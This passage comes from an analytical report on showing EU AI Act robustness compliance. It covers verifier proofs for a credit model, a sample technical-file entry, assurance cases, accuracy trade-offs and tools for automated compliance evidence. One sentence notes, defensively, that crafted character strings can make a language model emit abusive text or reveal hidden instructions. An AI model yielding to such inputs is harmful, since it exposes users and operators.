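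The cases are also less independent than they appear in the table. Collins took part in ForMuLA and the cruising-altitude trial, and Cofer co-wrote the studies of the bearing network and the Boeing network and the account of the trial. One experienced team can show that the methods work, but a smaller company may need much more time. The public accounts give little information about how much staff time the work took, and none reports whether a verified network had fewer failures over years of service.

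The typical Annex III system differs from these cases in more than size. Engineers can agree that an aircraft should turn away from an oncoming intruder, but recruiters may disagree about which of two candidates is better, and even a perfect verifier could not settle that. If a recruiting system uses a language model to read CVs, its inputs also have no physical ranges, and the model is far too large for current verifiers.

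Credit scoring lies somewhere in between. Few would object to the rule that an additional missed payment must not raise the score, and a lender could reasonably try to prove today that its model follows this rule. But it would be much harder to agree on how similar two groups' approval rates should be, or how large an error in the income data the model must tolerate.

The procedure differs too. Collins could discuss its evidence with the FAA before applying for approval, and Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that authorities publish more such agreements for common uses. For a credit model, no outside body has to examine the proof before sale, so even if several lenders prove monotonicity, other providers may never learn which proofs an authority would accept.

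## Combining proofs, tests and documents in one conformity file

A lender that has proved a property of its credit model still has to combine the proof with test reports, failure-rate estimates and descriptions of procedures in a technical file. The table shows what each kind of evidence can establish for six requirements of the AI Act.

| Demand | Documents | Tests | Statistical bounds | Proofs |
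|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate robustness (Article 15) | Why the provider considers its chosen level sufficient | Performance under the disturbances tried | Upper limit on the failure rate in conditions like the sample | No failure anywhere in the perturbation set, for each input proved |
| Resilience to faults (Article 15(4)) | Which backups and procedures exist | Whether the assembled system copes with simulated faults | How often random faults cause a failure | No fault up to a stated size changes the model's output |
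| Resistance to adversarial inputs (Article 15(5)) | Which access controls and responses exist | That an attack works; a failed attack shows little | Little from plain sampling; a safe radius, with stated confidence, from randomised smoothing | No alteration within the perturbation set works, whoever makes it |
| Testing against preset thresholds (Article 9) | When and why the provider chose the threshold | Whether the measured result meets it | Whether the result meets it with stated confidence | Share of test inputs proved, which the provider can compare with a threshold |
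| Signed test reports (Annex IV) | Who takes responsibility, and since when | The results themselves | Sample size and confidence level | A result that others can recheck if they have the weights |
| Consistency over the lifecycle (Article 15(1)) | The plan for retests and the record of changes | Performance of each new version on recent data | Whether the failure rate has risen by more than chance explains | Validity for one version of the model, even if the population changes |

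The other evidence in the file depends on the documents, although documents alone never show how a system behaves. A failure rate of 0.2% means little until the provider has written down what it measured, on which applicants, and why it set the limit at 0.5%. Under the compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a provider has to justify its own benchmark where no recognised one exists, for example by comparing it with the academic literature. It also has to consider whether its design would let it switch to new EU benchmarks later.

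### The entry for a proof

Suppose the provider of the credit model wants to show that small errors in recorded income do not change its decisions. It takes the 10,000 past applications from its random test and tries to prove, for each one, that no income within 10% of the recorded figure would change the decision. The entry in the technical file could look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
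|---|---|
| Property | Same decision for every income in the perturbation set, with the score at least 0.001 away from the cutoff |
| Perturbation set | Recorded income plus or minus 10%, all other fields unchanged |
| Justification of the set | Comparison of 5,000 recorded incomes with payslips: 100 (2%) were wrong by more than 10% |
| Inputs | 10,000 applications from 2024 to 2026, kept out of training |
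| Threshold | At least 98% proved; approved on 1 February 2027 |
| Model | Version 4.2, with the hash of the weight file |
| Verifier | α,β-CROWN, 2026 competition version, at most 60 seconds per application |
| Numerical assumptions | The verifier treats numbers as exact; the product uses 32-bit numbers; largest difference in scores seen in tests: 0.00002 |
| Result | 9,880 proved (98.8%), 80 refuted (0.8%), 40 undecided (0.4%) |
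| Not covered | Missed payments entered twice, errors in several fields at once, whether the decision is right |
| Signatures | Engineer who ran the verifier; head of credit risk, who approved the set and the threshold; 15 March 2027 |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash, so an examiner can use it to confirm that the proof is about the model on sale.

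In the random test, only 0.2% of decisions flipped, but the verifier refuted the property for 0.8% of applications. Both figures can be correct because the test shifted each income once, while the verifier looked for any income in the range that would change the decision. The 40 undecided applications have to count as not robust when the result is compared with the threshold. Some or all of them may be robust, so the true share of robust applications in the sample lies between 98.8% and 99.2%.

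The margin of 0.001 protects against rounding. It is 50 times the largest difference seen in tests, but nobody has proved that a larger difference cannot occur.

The two signatures cover separate judgements. An engineer can confirm that the verifier ran correctly, but someone responsible for credit risk should be accountable for choosing 10%.

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) offers templates that would help to organise such material. Data, models and applications have separate templates, which refer to each other to avoid recording the same information twice. The payslip comparison would go in the data file and the proof in the model file. The application file would explain what happens to applicants like the 80 refuted ones, whom the bank might send to a loan officer.

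### Assurance cases

The entry does not yet explain why 98.8% supports the claim that the model is robust enough. An assurance case is a written argument that links such a claim to its evidence step by step. The claim trees in the Fraunhofer IKS framework are arguments of this kind.

Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, use a common notation for these arguments, the Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a goal, and a strategy divides it into smaller goals until a piece of evidence can support each one. Context and justifications record the assumptions, and counterclaims record what could undermine the argument. For the credit model, part of the case might read:

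- **Goal:** Wrong incomes change at most 4% of lending decisions.
- **Context:** Salaried applicants for consumer loans.
- **Strategy:** Treat errors of up to 10% separately from larger ones.
- **Goal for larger errors:** They are rare. The evidence is the payslip comparison.
- **Goal for errors of up to 10%:** They seldom matter. The evidence is the set of proofs.
- **Counterclaim:** Applicants may change, so that neither sample represents them. The response is to repeat both checks every quarter.

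An income error can change a decision only if it exceeds 10% or if the applicant belongs to the group without a proof. The payslip comparison bounds the share of larger errors at about 2.4%, and the proofs bound the share of applicants without a guarantee at about 1.4%, each with 97.5% confidence. Together, these bounds imply with at least 95% confidence that income errors change at most about 3.9% of decisions. The true share is probably much lower, since many large errors make no difference and most small ones do not change even a sensitive decision. Supporting the goal requires both pieces of evidence, because the proofs do not cover large errors and the payslip comparison contains no information about the model.

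Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues identify 23 duties in the Act that relate to robustness or security, 15 of them for providers of high-risk systems. Their worked example concerns Article 15(5) and language models. Certain combinations of characters can make a language model produce abusive text or reveal hidden instructions. The provider could begin with a simple filter, refine it by testing which characters affect its model, and eventually retrain the model. The assurance case would connect each defence to the duty and to the attacks it is meant to stop.

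Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still build the arguments by hand, which makes them laborious to update when the law, the system or the known attacks change. An assurance case also cannot make weak evidence stronger. Assessors should look especially for missing counterclaims, because a provider has little reason to record objections that would undermine its own argument.

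### When one kind of evidence conflicts with another

A model can perform poorly even when the properties proved about it hold. In a recession, the credit model might approve many people who then default, although the proofs about income errors would remain valid. Stability is only useful if the model performs well to begin with, so Tamponi and colleagues assume that a provider has established the system's performance under normal conditions before it assesses robustness. The provider still has a duty of accuracy, and if monitoring after sale shows that the model no longer meets the Act's requirements, the provider has to correct or withdraw it, even if the proofs still hold.

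A harder conflict arises when a provider can make a model provable only by making it less accurate, as happened with the certified image networks. Suppose the manufacturer of the heart monitor has two networks with equal numbers of false alarms. Network A detects 96% of dangerous rhythms on clean signals but only 60% when there is electrical hum. Network B, trained to be provable, detects 90% on clean signals and 88% with hum. If 5% of dangerous rhythms occur with hum, A detects 94.2% overall and B only 89.9%. B is the better choice only if more than about 18% of dangerous rhythms occur with hum. The manufacturer might also avoid the choice by keeping A and adding a filter against hum.

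Article 15 requires an appropriate level of both accuracy and robustness, and the Act does not rank them. Article 9 calls for an "appropriate balance" between measures, and the provider has to record the trade-offs in the technical documentation. Nolte and colleagues likewise leave it to the provider to balance the two and document the decision. The provider must meet both requirements but can do without the proof, because no article requires one. In the example, the manufacturer would have good grounds to choose A and explain why in the file. It could not choose A if 60% detection with hum left an unacceptable risk.

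Other design choices besides provability have this effect. Tamponi and colleagues mention batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the signals inside a network during training. It improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attacks. A provider may therefore make such a trade-off without noticing, and an examiner who sees only the final accuracy would miss it too.

A file can also be complete without containing useful evidence of how the system behaves. One item in a yes-or-no checklist for Article 15 from Fraunhofer FOKUS, another German research institute, is that robustness test reports "have been completed and recorded". A provider could truthfully tick that box with a report on three easy tests, or with a report showing that the system failed. Such a checklist helps find missing documents, but Article 11 requires documentation that demonstrates compliance.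 A file with every heading filled in does not meet that duty if its contents show nothing about how the system performs, and a robust system with an empty file does not comply either.

### Could the Act oblige a provider to use proofs?

Providers can now prove useful properties of some small models within minutes. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults, and Article 8 and Recital 74 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) tie its requirements to the generally acknowledged state of the art. One could conclude that providers must use proofs wherever feasible. No authority has yet had to decide this, since the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027.

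Legal writing offers some support for such a duty. Nolte and colleagues treat "as resilient as possible" as the measure of appropriate robustness, which makes it hard for a provider to stop at an arbitrary level. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the state of the art as a benchmark that rises over time. Once safer algorithms, robust training or better testing practices are established, a provider should adopt them or have a compelling reason not to. A risk that was acceptable when nobody could reduce it may become unacceptable once someone can. By the same reasoning, if a lender's competitors routinely checked that an extra missed payment never raises a score, the lender would eventually have to explain why it had not.

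A verifier can also uncover faults, as in the Boeing project, where it found an encounter in which the aircraft failed to turn away. Article 9 obliges providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and a provider should not be able to avoid learning of a fault by not using a free and fast tool. Article 9 is therefore a stronger argument for searching for counterexamples than for presenting a finished proof.

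However, Article 15(4) concerns how resilient the system is, not how the provider shows it. A proof doesn't change the network's weights, so if two lenders sell the same model and only one has proved a property of it, the two products are equally resilient. Certified training does change the model, but it may reduce accuracy, which Article 15 also requires.

Another objection is that proofs about neural networks are too immature to count as the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. Even the aviation authorities do not require them, and most verifiers in the 2026 competition made at least one error. It would be odd to find a lender in breach for not using a method that no supervisor is known to have accepted for credit scoring.

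The argument from cost is less clear. Teichmann interprets the Act through the safety engineering principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider may stop when a further measure would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth. For example, a manufacturer would not have to spend a year on proofs about a heart monitor if a second, simpler alarm gave more protection for less money. Teichmann reads "as far as possible" in Article 15 as expressing the same principle. The Act's wording does not quite support this, since Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks by design "as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. However, proportionality is a general principle of EU law, and an authority would have to respect it when interpreting these phrases.

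On balance, the Act does not currently impose a general duty to prove robustness. The case for such a duty is strongest where a model has few inputs, the property is uncontroversial and a tool can check it quickly, as with monotonicity in a small credit model. A provider of such a model would be wise to attempt the proof or record why it did not. The objections are much stronger for the heart monitor, because there is still no usable formula for shivering. If the future harmonised standard lists proofs among the accepted methods, it would become harder to call them immature, but a provider could still choose another method on the list.

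### Retraining and repeated verification

A provider that uses proofs has to repeat them after every retraining. For the credit model, if the proofs for the 10,000 applications take two seconds each on average, the whole set takes about five and a half hours, which a lender could run every month. For a larger network in the heart monitor, if 1,000 signals were still undecided after a time limit of ten minutes each, those signals alone would take about a week on one computer.

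The provider can reuse some of the earlier work. It can first run the new model on the old counterexamples, which takes almost no time and shows whether retraining has removed them. It can also try the old case distinctions before starting a new search. For the retrained loan model whose second unit became max(0, *x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂), the old split immediately gives a lower bound of −0.006, which is below zero, and shows the provider which kind of applicant to examine.

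Planning for retraining from the start also helps, because changes that the technical documentation sets out in advance do not require a new conformity assessment. The lender could commit to using a retrained model only if it passes the ordinary tests and the verifier again proves the property for at least 98% of a fresh sample. Otherwise, the old model stays in place. A change outside the plan, such as a new type of model, might still count as a substantial modification.

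Each version of the system needs its own record. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating every version of the documentation as unchangeable, so that somebody can later reconstruct the system's state at a given time. Otherwise an investigator examining a refusal from March might find only the proof for a replacement model introduced in April.

### Models from other companies, and people who can assess them

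Many providers do not have the model weights that a verifier needs. A bank that reads payslips with a language model may have access to the model only through an online service. The bank then can't run a verifier on the model, and it may not notice when the supplier replaces the model with a new version. A language model would be too large to verify anyway, but a manufacturer that buys a small heartbeat classifier as a locked component has the same problem.

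The provider then has several options. It can ask the supplier to prove the property and deliver a certificate, although somebody with access to the weights still has to check it. It can make the weights available to the notified body alone, if the supplier agrees in the contract. Or it can restrict the proof to its own part of the system and test the rest. The assurance case for the credit model already takes this last approach. The payslip comparison measures how often the recorded income is badly wrong, whether a clerk or a language model entered it, and the proof covers what the scoring model does with smaller errors. The lender would have to repeat the comparison whenever the supplier changes the language model.

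Assessors also need unusual skills. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing earlier research, that the technical documentation requires advanced knowledge of both law and technology, which is rare among software developers and lawyers. Formal verification adds a third specialism. An assessor who has never seen a VNN-LIB query could easily miss that the provider forgot to reverse the last condition.

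Two simple checks would catch many mistakes and require little training. The assessor can run the model on random incomes from the perturbation set, since a single changed decision refutes the proof. The assessor can also give the verifier a plainly false property, such as that the decision stays the same for any income from zero to a million euros. If the tool reports a proof for applicants whose decision obviously changes within that range, the tool or the query is wrong. An expert still has to judge whether the perturbation set is realistic, which requires knowledge of lending more than of mathematics.

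### Machine-readable evidence

Much of this record-keeping could run automatically. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) adapt OSCAL, a format that the US standards institute NIST developed for security controls. Each control in their version contains a metric, a threshold and a consequence if the system fails. They add 16 properties for AI, including the reason for a threshold, the criterion for accepting the remaining risk and who took part in the decision.

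The software works in three layers. A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file, which the team stores with the source code. While the training program runs, seven probes collect evidence such as hashes of the data and the model, a list of software components and details of the computer. The third layer calculates the metrics, compares them with the thresholds and logs a failure, issues a warning or stops the program. Each run produces new results, so the auditor does not receive a six-month-old report.

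Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested this on a credit scorer trained on 1,000 records from a public German dataset. Its accuracy was 79.5%, above the 70% minimum. The training data failed the age check because the ratio between the age groups' shares of favourable outcomes was 0.286, and the policy required more than 0.50. The software automatically opened a risk entry and a task to correct the problem. A correction then reduced the difference in approval rates between men and women to 1.2 percentage points but did not solve the age problem.

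One result also shows why an assessor should not rely on a reported pass. The results table gives a ratio of 0.818 for sex in the training data, which is above the minimum of 0.80. But the detailed rates reported for the same check, 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, give a ratio of 0.787, which is below it.

The second test used a pipeline that marks 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The team downloaded the finished model instead of training one, as a hospital or device maker might. The software recorded a hash of the weights and 47 dependencies, and produced 37 rows of results for different age groups and sexes. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues do not report the values in those rows, so the test shows that the software can document a downloaded model but not how well the model works. They also place medical devices under Annex III, although these fall under Annex I. The first author founded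 the company that maintains the open-source software.

None of the five controls for the credit scorer concerns robustness, but the format could include one that does. A lender could use the share of applications for which robustness is proved as the metric, set the threshold at 98%, and cite the payslip comparison as the reason for the perturbation set. The software could then automate the release rule by blocking any retrained model that falls below the threshold. Authorities would still have to recognise the format before a provider could submit such files in place of ordinary documents.

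### Generating requirements with TERE4AI

Automation can also start with the legal text. TERE4AI, an open-source tool that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues evaluated in November 2026, stores the amended Act as a network of provisions and duties. It reads a system's documentation, proposes facts about the system and lets a person correct them. A fixed script then determines the risk level, and a language model writes requirements for that system, each citing the provisions it is based on.

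The team ran the tool on two public projects, a program that ranks job applicants' CVs and one that outlines organs in medical scans. It generated 250 requirements. Five experts in AI ethics rated a random sample of 37, all from Articles 9 to 15. A majority rated all 37 as correct and complete, 35 as clear and 36 as specific to the system.

These ratings are encouraging but weak evidence. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so they hardly distinguish good requirements from mediocre ones. The experts' agreement was slightly below chance, with a standard coefficient of −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). The experts were not lawyers, and they judged each requirement only against the provisions it cited, without checking whether the tool had missed any. They also disagreed about the medical program's risk level. Three considered it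 high-risk, one considered it prohibited and one could not tell.

The team also had a second language model rate the same 37 requirements. It matched the majority on correctness and completeness every time, but a program that always gave a high score would have done the same, and would have done better on clarity and specificity. A provider should therefore not let such a model approve requirements on its own.

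TERE4AI reads only documentation, not code. Five of the 18 sampled requirements for the CV program named particular code files, which no expert opened, so the study did not test whether the software could meet those requirements. Some experts also said that subjective wording left unclear how much a provider has to do and how anyone would verify it. For robustness, the lender itself would still have to choose the 10%, the 98% and the method of proof. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues do not claim that a system following the generated requirements complies with the Act.
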